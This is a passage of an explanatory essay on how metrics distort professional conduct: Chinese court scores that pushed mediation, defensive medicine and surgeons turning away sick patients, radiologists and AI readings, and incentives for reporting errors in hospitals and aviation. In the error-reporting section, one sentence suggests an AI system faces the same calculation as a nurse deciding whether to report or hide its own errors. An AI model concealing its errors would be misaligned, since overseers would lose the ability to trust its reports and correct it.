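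Court J's leaders told each division to work out why its decisions had been changed, which may have made some judges more careful. But when a committee of senior judges reviewed the 16 cases that the intermediate court had changed in the first quarter of 2012, it rated eight of the original decisions "satisfactory", six "basically satisfactory" and only two "unsatisfactory". The committee had an obvious interest in clearing its own court, but some of its objections were specific. In a hit-and-run case, it said, the intermediate court had ordered a retrial without explaining which facts were unclear. The committee believed the intermediate court did this because the defendant's sister had been sending letters to everyone and it wanted to stay out of trouble.

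Higher courts also had their own indices, which rose when they corrected lower courts' final judgments. Each correction therefore rewarded the higher court and penalised the lower one, which gave both a reason to argue over what counted as an error.

The discussion of mediation in the newsletters is franker. In Court J's province, the mediation rate had a weight of 12% and the withdrawal rate 5%. When the parties settled privately, the plaintiff usually withdrew the case. A senior official urged judges to get these parties to register their deal as a court mediation instead, which would raise the score without settling any more disputes.

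The official also explained that mediating a case under the standard procedure, in which a panel of judges hears complicated disputes, raised the score more than mediating one under the simplified procedure, in which a single judge hears easy ones. Some basic-level courts therefore started most cases under the simplified procedure and moved them to the standard one when they were about to settle and no longer needed a trial. Cases that did not settle stayed under the simplified procedure, where they lowered the mediation rate less.

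Nationally, the overall score rose almost every year from 2007 but dipped slightly in 2014. That December the SPC abandoned the scheme. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators* reports that the SPC cancelled the rankings of courts and turned most targets into reference data, after its own fieldwork and criticism from lower courts. It also told courts to stop turning away new cases at the end of the year to protect their closure rates. Shortly before, it had complained that courts were treating the data as an end in itself. Evidently the SPC was not convinced that judging had improved as much as the scores had.

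### Was it the penalty for reversals?

Judges did have an incentive to avoid judgments, but they also had several other reasons to mediate. The weights in *An Uphill Battle* show how many of those reasons were part of the same score.

| What the index measured | Share of overall score | How mediation could help |
|---|---|---|
| First-instance judgments reversed or sent back | 7.6% | No judgment to appeal |
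| Judgments in force that courts later corrected | 8.4% | Settlements are reopened less often |
| Applications to reopen a case | 3.0% | Fewer dissatisfied parties |
| Speed (five indices) | 14.4% | Can close a difficult case sooner |
| Mediation rate | 2.4% | Raises it directly |
| Withdrawal rate | 1.8% | A private settlement can end in withdrawal |

The two indices on corrected judgments had almost four times the combined weight of mediation and withdrawal, but not necessarily four times the influence. Each additional mediation was certain to count towards the mediation rate, but at Court J's reversal rate, a judge would have had to settle about 150 average cases to avoid one reversal. The penalty gave judges a strong reason to settle the few cases that looked likely to be reversed on appeal, but little reason to settle the rest.

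This difference can be used to test the explanations against each other. Judges who mainly wanted to avoid reversals should have pushed hardest for settlement where an appeal was likely to succeed, while judges who mainly wanted the reward for mediation should have looked for the easiest settlements. Court J's relabelling of withdrawn cases as mediations fits the second explanation, because a withdrawn case already leaves no judgment to reverse. *Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (2018), based on long fieldwork at a court in central China, also favours the second explanation. That court sought the largest rise in its mediation rate with the least burden and risk to itself, and used scarce resources on unnecessary mediation, some of it far from any courtroom.

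Timing doesn't separate the explanations. Wang Shengjun, who became president of the SPC in 2008, promoted mediation as a way to keep society harmonious, and the SPC began testing the indices that same year. Reversal rates already mattered to judges before 2008, so the penalty alone can't easily explain why mediation became so much more prominent under Wang. The end of the scheme doesn't separate the explanations either, because the SPC relaxed the reversal and mediation targets in the same decision.

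*An Uphill Battle* also draws on the views of judges at basic-level and intermediate courts, who broadly support its account of a system that pushed them towards settlement. The fear of reversal quite plausibly added to that push, especially in difficult cases, but nobody has measured how much.

Researchers could answer the question with case records that showed how likely each dispute was to end in a reversal, given what the court knew at filing. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could compare judges who had just been reversed with colleagues who had received similar cases and had not. If the recently reversed judges then settled more of their reversal-prone cases through mediation, while the reward for mediation stayed the same, the penalty would be the likely cause. Researchers could also look at disputes in which the first judgment is final, where mediation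 earns the same reward but there is no appeal to avoid. Provinces could adjust the weights, and one that raised only the weight on reversals would have provided a natural experiment, but they mostly made small changes to indices such as the mediation rate.

None of this would show whether litigants were worse off. To find out, experts would have to compare a random sample of settlements with judgments in similar disputes.

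### What replaced the scheme

Scoring continued after 2014, though without the national rankings. Courts went back to the clearance rate, which compares the cases a court closes with those it takes in, and judges remained under pressure to finish old cases. From 2015 the SPC gave judges more freedom to issue judgments without a superior's approval, but made them answerable for those judgments for life.

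Courts developed internal reviews to decide who was at fault. One suburban court, Court T, reviewed 169 cases from late 2020 to 2022, most of which a higher court had changed or sent back. The intermediate court thought Court T's judges had made a mistake in more than 60% of the 169 cases. After its own review, Court T found fault in 74, or 44%. Separating reversals from errors is an improvement in principle, since two competent judges can disagree. But the reviewers were colleagues of the judges under review, and some were reluctant to cost them a bonus. Cases that nobody had appealed were also much less likely to be reviewed, so judges still had a reason to prefer settlements.

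The penalties could be large compared with the rewards. At Court T, a judge lost two points for a minor error, while judges in many city courts earned about one point for closing 100 cases without a reversal. With those numbers, a judge who writes a judgment loses points on average if the chance of a recorded error is above 0.5%. Judges can't refuse a case, but they can avoid most of that risk by closing it through mediation.

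In 2023 the SPC began trialling a new national set of indicators and brought them fully into force in January 2024. That July, China Daily's *SPC holds consultation meeting on judicial adjudication data analysis for H1* (2024) counted 26 indicators, 23 of which had improved on the year before. Many now have a target range, and a court already within the range has less reason to keep improving its figures than one that must beat its neighbours.

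One of the most prominent indicators is the case ratio, which compares the number of disputes with the number of court proceedings they generate. *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (Fan 樊, 2025), a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges, reports that the 2024 edition of the indicators gives a target range of 1.41 to 1.54 proceedings per dispute. A basic-level court that Fan visited set a target of 1.42 for 2023 and turned it into three annual targets for each judge: how many first-instance cases ended without an appeal, how many led to a petition for retrial, and how many losing parties complied voluntarily. Judges who missed a target lost points in their appraisal and could not receive honours.

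The case ratio is in one way a cruder measure of error than the reversal rate, because even a failed appeal raises it. This gives judges another reason to mediate. But the ratio can also expose some bad settlements. If one side agrees under pressure and then doesn't pay, the other side has to ask the court to enforce the deal, and that proceeding also raises the ratio.

It is unclear how much judges still care about their scores. A manager in one court told Fan that the best and worst performers differed by only about 1,000 yuan a year in pay, and that colleagues often took turns to receive honours. Under the old scheme, some bonuses doubled a judge's salary. Fan still warns that judges may follow the data at the expense of the merits of a case. One example Fan gives of judges responding strategically to supervision is how they decide whether to refer a case to the court's adjudication committee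 when referral is optional.

Approval in advance has also partly returned. Since 2023, under a system called *yuehe*, court leaders have had to read and approve draft judgments in a wider range of cases before the court can issue them. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) says this corrects weak supervision, but it also gives a judge someone to share the blame with. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) describes *yuehe* as a notable concern of the current SPC president, Zhang Jun.

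The Supreme People's Court (SPC) has kept the indicators but reduced their number. It was still meeting to review the national figures in October 2025, according to China Daily's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters, calling for continued focus* (2025). In July 2026, the SPC's *上半年数据会商，抓显绩更重潜绩* (2026) reported a two-month trial of a shorter list, intended to work like a health check. Later that month, the SPC's *梳理问题 研判态势 优简指标 狠抓落实* (2026) announced a cut from 16 indicators to 11. The SPC also praised improvements in the case ratio and the appeal rate, and told courts to connect the assessment of cases with the appraisal of judges. The announcement does not list the 11 indicators, so it is unclear whether they still include the reversal rate.

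By October 2026 the courts were meeting every indicator that has a target range, according to Legal Daily's *确保优质高效完成全年审判执行任务* (2026). The old scheme also produced good figures until shortly before the SPC abandoned it, so meeting the targets is weak evidence that judges are making fewer mistakes.

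## Doctors facing lawsuits and published death rates

Patients or their families can sue American doctors for malpractice after a bad result, and a few states also publish the death rates of individual heart surgeons. Lawsuits mostly seem to make doctors order more tests, while published death rates have probably made some of them turn away very sick patients.

### Defensive medicine

Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* defines defensive medicine as care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears a lawsuit. Researchers divide it into two kinds. In assurance behaviour, a form of cover-seeking, doctors order extra tests, procedures and referrals. In avoidance behaviour, a form of withdrawal, they keep away from risky procedures and patients.

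The best-known survey comes from David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, they questioned Pennsylvania doctors in May 2003, when several major malpractice insurers had left the state since 2000 and premiums had risen sharply. The 824 doctors worked in emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopedic surgery, neurosurgery, obstetrics and gynecology, or radiology. Fox News' *Doctors malpractice fears hurt health care* reports that 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals. Some also avoided patients with complex medical problems, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) notes.

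These figures show that nearly all of these doctors sometimes practised defensively, but not how often, or how many of the tests they would have ordered anyway. The doctors answered during a dispute over their own premiums, so they had an interest in showing that lawsuits hurt patients. The researchers had deliberately picked the specialties at highest risk of being sued, so the 93% shouldn't be applied to doctors in general. A survey can also miss defensive habits so ingrained that doctors no longer notice them, which *Defensive Medicine in Israel* describes.

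Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine are much lower than one might expect from the survey. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* cites an estimate that 2.9% of hospital inpatient costs are purely defensive and another 10.1% partly so. One of the most detailed national estimates put the total at $55 billion in 2008, or 2.8% of US health spending.

The same review cites evidence that extra spending protects doctors from malpractice claims. Doctors whose hospital patients cost about $39,000 on average had a 0.3% chance of a claim in a year, compared with 1.5% for those whose patients cost about $20,000. The review concludes that assurance behaviour works. It may, but the extra spending could also have prevented real mistakes, or the lower-spending doctors could have had different patients. One way to tell whether the extra spending helps patients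 or only protects doctors is to check whether patients who can't sue, or can't sue for as much, end up in worse health.

### When patients cannot sue

In the second half of the 1980s many US states restricted malpractice suits, for instance by capping damages. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied how these reforms affected elderly heart patients. They used records of everyone on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who was treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors lowered medical spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. According to a later Hoover Institution account, the data covered both heart attacks and a milder form of the same disease, so the two economists could check whether the reforms affected severe cases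 differently. The design is weakened by the fact that states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

The US military provides a cleaner test. Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their families and military retirees can, and anybody can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this rule to estimate what immunity from lawsuits does to spending. Let *A* be average spending on active-duty patients and *D* average spending on dependents and retirees. In its simplest form the comparison is

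$$\text{effect of immunity} = (A_{\text{military}} - A_{\text{civilian}}) - (D_{\text{military}} - D_{\text{civilian}})$$

The first bracket compares soldiers who can't sue with soldiers who can. But military hospitals may be cheaper for everyone, so the second bracket subtracts the gap between military and civilian hospitals for patients who can sue at either. Because soldiers may also choose their hospital according to how ill they are, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of several base hospitals, which forced many soldiers into civilian care.

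Both methods gave about the same answer. Immunity lowered inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients on measures that included deaths and readmissions. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, adds that the data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing.

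If the threat of lawsuits had mainly made doctors more careful, patients who could sue should have done better. Neither study found this, so doctors probably did most of the extra spending to protect themselves. The military evidence on health is inconclusive because active-duty soldiers are healthier than most people, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Kessler and McClellan's evidence is stronger on this point because far more of their elderly heart patients were at risk of dying. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, and doctors who are paid for each test might respond differently to the same legal risk.

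Neither study provides much evidence about avoidance. Both examine patients who received treatment, so they would largely miss patients a nervous specialist had declined to see.

### How New York adjusts for risk

Published death rates put more direct pressure on doctors to choose their patients. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November 1992.

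A raw death rate would make surgeons who take on the sickest patients look like bad surgeons. New York therefore adjusts for risk. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe the method. Hospitals report whether each patient has any of about 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. A statistical model, fitted to past patients, turns these into a predicted chance of dying in hospital. Adding up the predictions gives the number of deaths one would expect if the hospital were average, and then

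$$\text{adjusted death rate} = \frac{\text{actual deaths}}{\text{predicted deaths}} \times \text{statewide death rate}$$

Suppose 6 of a hospital's 200 patients die and the model predicted 8 deaths. The raw rate of 3% is worse than the statewide average of 2.55% that Cutler and colleagues report for the 1990s, but the adjusted rate is 1.9%. So in principle, accepting a sick patient does not worsen a surgeon's adjusted rate.

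In practice, surgeons still have good reasons to refuse some patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that doctors know more about their patients than any database records. The database may show that two patients have diabetes, while the surgeon can see that one has a much worse case. If the model predicts a 5% risk of death and the surgeon correctly expects 10%, accepting that patient adds an average of 0.05 predicted deaths and 0.10 actual deaths to the surgeon's record.

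Luck can also hurt a surgeon's score, even if the predictions are right. An average surgeon who does 100 operations, each with a 2.5% risk of death, has about an 11% chance of five or more deaths, at least double the expected number. Very sick patients make the score less predictable, since one patient with a 20% risk adds about as much variance as sixteen patients with a 1% risk. Surgeons also have more to lose from bad luck than to gain from good luck, because a few extra deaths can put them at the bottom of a public ranking. Los Angeles police officers were in a similar position, since they couldn't rule out a complaint however careful they were.

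Weak surgeons have another reason to avoid sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues suggest that the gap between good and bad surgeons is widest on the hardest cases. A mediocre surgeon who operates only on fairly healthy people can get results almost as good as an excellent surgeon's, and adjusting death rates for patients' health can't do much to correct this.

### Who got surgery after the reports

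In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass because of the reports, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for a severely ill patient.

To test this, Dranove and colleagues studied patients whom surgeons had not selected. A heart attack is an emergency, so the people who reach hospital with one are much the same whether or not the state publishes surgeons' results. The researchers used Medicare records of 1.77 million heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured how sick patients already were by their hospital care in the previous year.

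Between 1990 and 1994, average hospital spending on bypass patients in the year before their surgery fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania and barely changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients, prior-year spending rose by 8 to 9% in both groups of states. So bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania had become healthier even though heart attack patients there had not.

The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of the reports on heart attack patients over the following year. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when the New York reports began to have an effect.

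| Within a year of the heart attack | Not in hospital the year before | In hospital the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 | −1.7 to −1.5 |
| Readmission for heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

Healthier patients got more bypasses, with little benefit. Sicker patients did not get more bypasses, and they got less angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a balloon on a catheter. Their readmissions for heart failure rose substantially; the rate for heart attack patients overall had been around 9%. The rise in deaths among sicker patients is less certain, because it is statistically significant under only one of the two assumptions. Hospital spending rose by about 3 to 4%, but this result disappeared when the researchers used only three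 neighbouring states for comparison.

In the main comparison, readmissions of sicker patients rose by more than their bypasses and angioplasties fell, so the missing procedures can't explain the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays also did harm, and that hospitals may have become warier of all invasive treatment for very sick people. That is plausible, but they didn't observe it directly. Only two states published these reports, so some other change in heart care there could also account for part of the result.

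The reports also did some good. Hospitals in the two states began to specialize more, and teaching hospitals took a larger share of the very sick. Dranove and colleagues treat teaching status as a rough indicator of quality. The study covers at most the first four years, so it would miss slower improvements.

### Studies that found no harm

Other researchers concluded that New York's reports were a success. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among the state's Medicare patients from 1987 to 1992, compared with 19% nationally. The share of New Yorkers who went to other states for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, when it should have risen if surgeons had been turning people away. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to get a bypass.

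The last finding is compatible with Dranove's, because bypasses can become more common even if all the extra operations go to healthier people. The fall in deaths is harder to interpret. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, as earlier studies had, they also found that the death rate fell, by about one percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier patients. Peterson and colleagues, however, reported that patients' risk before surgery was rising, though they studied an earlier period, mostly before New York named individual surgeons. According to Cutler and colleagues, another study found that bypass deaths fell about as much in Massachusetts, which wasn't publishing death rates at the time.

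Cutler and colleagues have better evidence that the reports improved care. They followed New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first named a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10%. All of the loss was among lower-risk patients, the opposite of what one would expect if the hospital had started to refuse hard cases. Its adjusted death rate dropped by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the state named it.

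Some of that improvement may be due to chance, since a hospital is more likely to be named after an unusually bad run. The study also compared hospitals within New York, so it would have missed the change if every surgeon in the state had become warier of the sickest patients in 1991. So Cutler's results are good evidence that a bad report didn't cause further refusals at the hospital concerned, but they don't contradict Dranove's finding about the state as a whole.

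Withdrawal can also help patients if the surgeons who withdraw are those with poor results. A study of 31 New York hospitals between 1989 and 2002, described by the Commonwealth Fund, found that these surgeons were more likely to give up the work. Patients could greatly reduce their risk of dying by choosing a top performer, but there was no real evidence that they used the reports to do so.

### Taking the sickest patients off the report

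New York also published death rates for angioplasty from 1992. The hardest cases were heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Zimmet (2016), in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, puts the death rate at about 0.6% for planned angioplasty and above 40% for patients in shock. One patient in shock adds about as many expected deaths as 70 planned cases. The state stopped counting patients in shock in 2006 because it worried that doctors were refusing them. The change began as a trial and became permanent in 2008.

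In New York, the share of shock patients who got an angioplasty rose from 30.5% in 2002–2005 to 39.7% afterwards, and the in-hospital death rate fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. DAIC's *Excluding High-Risk Patients from Public Reporting Linked to Improved PCI Outcomes* (2016) compares New York with four other states. Doctors became 28% more likely to perform the procedure in New York and 9% more likely in the other states, while mortality fell by 24% and 9% respectively.

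These results suggest that published death rates had been keeping patients from a treatment that could save them. But the improvement seems too large for the treatment alone to explain. Relative to the other states, angioplasty in New York rose by roughly 6 percentage points and deaths fell by roughly 7, so each extra procedure would have had to save more than one life. Doctors may also have begun to record shock in patients who were less ill. As a sign of this kind of behaviour, Zimmet reports that shock patients in New York became more likely after the change to get right heart catheterization, a test that can help to qualify a case for exclusion, even though the test was becoming less common among heart attack patients in general. Ordering that test to keep a possible death out of the statistics is a form of concealment.

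A second study makes the effect of the exclusion look less certain. In *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016) matched shock patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish death rates.

| Shock patients who got an angioplasty | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
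| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

Bangalore told Healio (2016) that New York's lower rates showed "a lingering effect of public reporting". That could explain why New York stayed behind, but not why the gap grew from 10 percentage points to 17 when the exclusion should have narrowed it. The study is much smaller than the one with four comparison states, which covered more than 45,000 patients, so I don't take the widening gap as proof that the exclusion failed. But Michigan's rise shows that much of New York's could have happened without any change in the rules.

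### Why lawsuits and death rates have different effects

A malpractice case depends largely on what the doctor did, so a surgeon who ordered every scan and got two second opinions will be in a stronger position in court if the patient dies. But the death still counts in full towards the published death rate, which depends only on what happened to patients. Seeking cover in this way therefore does almost nothing for the death rate, which a surgeon can improve only by operating better or by choosing safer patients.

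Lawsuits also punish many errors of omission, provided the patient is already in the doctor's care. A patient can sue over a tumour that a doctor failed to look for, but has much less reason to sue over a scan that turned out to be unnecessary. This pushes doctors to do more. Published death rates, by contrast, don't penalise a surgeon for refusing to operate, because a patient who dies without surgery doesn't appear in any surgeon's figures.

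Some Pennsylvania specialists also avoided complex patients for fear of lawsuits, so the contrast isn't absolute. But neither ordering extra tests nor avoiding sicker patients is by itself a move to work whose errors go unseen. Extra tests leave more records for a lawyer to examine, and a surgeon who takes only healthier patients still has every death counted. Doctors could have tried to avoid the bypass reports by sending their sickest patients for angioplasty instead, but Dranove and colleagues found that angioplasty fell as well. This is weaker evidence for New York, which soon began reporting on angioplasty too.

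Counting deaths among all patients with an illness, instead of only those who had an operation, gives doctors less reason to refuse surgery, because a patient's death counts whether or not they operate. California and Wisconsin reported deaths this way during the same period, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that bypass surgery there shifted towards healthier patients. However, those reports used less detailed clinical data and may have had little influence on doctors.

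### Doctors who overrule AI

When an AI system has read the same medical scan as a doctor, juries can judge the doctor's mistake against what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. They considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, warned that radiologists who use AI could be worse off legally than if they had worked without it.

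An experiment published in March 2026 tested whether the way radiologists use AI software affects how much they are blamed for a missed diagnosis. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged on a scan. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had looked twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the 22-percentage-point difference measures only how well a second look protects against blame. In a real hospital, a second look might also help patients by catching some bleeds.

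Agreeing with the AI also seems to protect doctors. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports earlier work by the same team, in which mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a reading that matched the AI's. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong also reduced the blame. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an older experiment on drug doses, in which people judging a doctor whose patient was harmed considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice.

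A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept the AI's warnings even when they look wrong, and to send more patients for follow-up scans. These experiments all use hypothetical cases, and according to AJMC (2026), the researchers caution that the 2026 study can't predict real verdicts. The experiments also measure what jurors think, not what radiologists do. The military's rules would allow a direct test, because soldiers' families can sue and soldiers can't. If radiologists at a base hospital dismissed fewer of the AI's false alarms for family members than for soldiers with similar scans, fear of lawsuits would be the likely reason.

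## Error reporting in hospitals and aviation

When a heart surgeon's patient dies in New York, the death counts in the surgeon's figures regardless of the surgeon's wishes. But a hospital often learns of smaller mistakes, such as a wrong dose, only if the person who made or noticed the mistake reports it. If the hospital penalizes reported mistakes, staff may not report them, so a ward with few recorded errors may be safe or may have staff who don't report errors.

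Suppose a nurse has given a wrong dose that did no visible harm. Let *R* be the penalty for an error the nurse reports, *H* the penalty for a hidden error that later comes to light, and *q* the chance that it does. Leaving conscience aside, the nurse does better by reporting only if

$$R < qH$$

If the penalty for a reported error (*R*) is 10, the penalty for a hidden error that is later discovered (*H*) is 20, and the chance of discovery (*q*) is 10%, then reporting brings a penalty of 10 and keeping quiet brings an average penalty of 2. The hospital would have to raise *H* above 100 or cut *R* below 2 to make reporting worthwhile. Where hidden errors are rarely discovered, even a mild penalty for reporting is enough to stop people from doing it. The same comparison applies to an AI system that can report its own errors.

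Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, note that nurses file most hospital incident reports and regard reporting as a professional duty. But nurses fear punishment and doubt that a report will change anything. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies workplaces that penalize staff for reporting as a major deterrent, along with heavy workloads and a lack of feedback.

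### Edmondson's study of drug errors

The organizational researcher Amy Edmondson came across this problem by accident in the early 1990s, when she joined a Harvard team counting drug errors in hospitals. Her 1996 paper opens with an evening nurse who found that a heart surgery patient had a bag of lidocaine hanging instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription, and none had noticed the mistake. Edmondson expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer such errors.

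Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, reports that trained investigators followed eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months. They reviewed charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed or could have harmed a patient, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

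Contrary to what Edmondson expected, units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlations for good working relationships and perceived performance were about the same. The association became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for severity of illness, which suggests that the best teams didn't have more detected errors just because they got the sickest patients.

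Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one clear outlier. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) adds that managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits. A nurse who had made an error in a punitive unit felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

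The best evidence for this explanation comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because somebody volunteered the information, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also turned up in the charts. If the better-led units had made many more mistakes, the correlation should have been strong for the charted errors too. Drug reactions that nobody could have prevented, which give staff nothing to hide, had no relationship with leadership.

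With only eight units, though, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated at 0.55 with detected errors, which wasn't significant either. The data also don't show that the open units made fewer errors, since even the chart-review correlation was positive. Edmondson says this part is speculation. Better teams may also look worse because they intercepted more errors before these reached the patient, and each interception added to the count.

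### When the safer unit records more errors

Differences in reporting can make the unit with fewer errors appear to have more. Suppose staff in an open unit make half as many errors as staff in a punitive unit but are four times as likely to report each one. The open unit would then report twice as many errors.

| Per 1,000 patient days | Open unit | Punitive unit |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 20 | 40 |
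| Share that staff report | 60% | 15% |
| Recorded errors | 12 | 6 |
| Errors found by a chart review that catches half | 10 | 20 |
| Of those, errors that staff had also reported | 6 | 3 |

A hospital director who sees only the recorded errors will conclude that the open unit is twice as dangerous. If the director puts a stricter manager in charge and reporting falls to 15%, the unit's recorded errors drop from 12 to 3. That looks like a 75% improvement even if staff make as many mistakes as before.

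The chart review gives the right ranking. It also lets the director estimate the true number of errors without knowing what share the review catches. In the open unit, staff had reported 6 of the 10 errors that reviewers found. This suggests that they report about 60% of all errors, so their 12 reports imply a total of 20. The same calculation gives 40 for the punitive unit. It assumes that staff are no more likely to report errors visible in the charts than other errors. If obvious errors tend to be both reported by staff and found by reviewers, the estimate will be too low.

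### Pilots who report to NASA

US aviation tries to remove the penalty for reporting while keeping penalties for breaking the rules. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that people in the industry weren't sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, set up the programme in 1975. It had NASA receive the reports because NASA could keep reporters anonymous.

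The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how reports are submitted and handled. Anybody can send one to NASA, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The reporter's identity appears only on a strip of the form, and NASA stamps this strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask for the original reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anybody, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

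The receipt gives a pilot further protection if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA can still find the pilot at fault, but will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have done.

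Reports of accidents and crimes get none of this protection. NASA sends both to the FAA with the reporter's name attached, and also sends accident reports to the accident investigators and crime reports to the Department of Justice. NASA tells people not to submit either kind, and gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of crimes.

A pilot who meets the conditions loses almost nothing by reporting and still risks *qH* by staying silent. A stricter FAA therefore gives pilots more reason to report, whereas a stricter nurse manager gives nurses less. AOPA says that pilots often file to get the waiver. Seeking cover in this way is useful, but it probably skews the reports towards violations that pilots think the FAA has noticed. The database is even more selective, because fewer than 20% of reports get into it, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. ASRS can therefore help investigators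 learn how things go wrong, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often they go wrong.

Seferian and colleagues say incident reporting has a long record of success in aviation and several other dangerous industries. They think hospitals have copied it badly, by passively collecting and classifying thousands of reports, many about similar low-risk events. Aviation also improved in many other ways over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of its safety comes from reporting.

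### Just culture

Hospitals can't offer anonymity as easily, since staff on a ward usually know who was on shift. Many have instead adopted the idea of a just culture, which *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) traces to the aviation industry of the 1980s. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* defines this as a culture that does not punish staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence or destructive acts.

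Reviewers sort behaviour into three categories. An honest error, such as misreading a label when tired, calls for support and perhaps a better label. Reckless behaviour means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, and may lead to discipline. At-risk behaviour falls between the two, and means skipping a safeguard because the danger seems small or because everybody else skips it.

People disagree about whether unsafe acts are honest errors, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed videos of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers, journalists and patient representatives. Participants' judgments matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement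 was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67.4%. In a nursing home scenario, 55.9% classified preparing the wrong medicine as an honest error, but 72.9% classified giving it to the wrong resident as at-risk behaviour.

The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so agreement in ordinary cases is probably higher. But they left out cases in which the patient died. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding* points out that people judge the same behaviour more harshly when the outcome is worse, so real reviews after a death could be less consistent.

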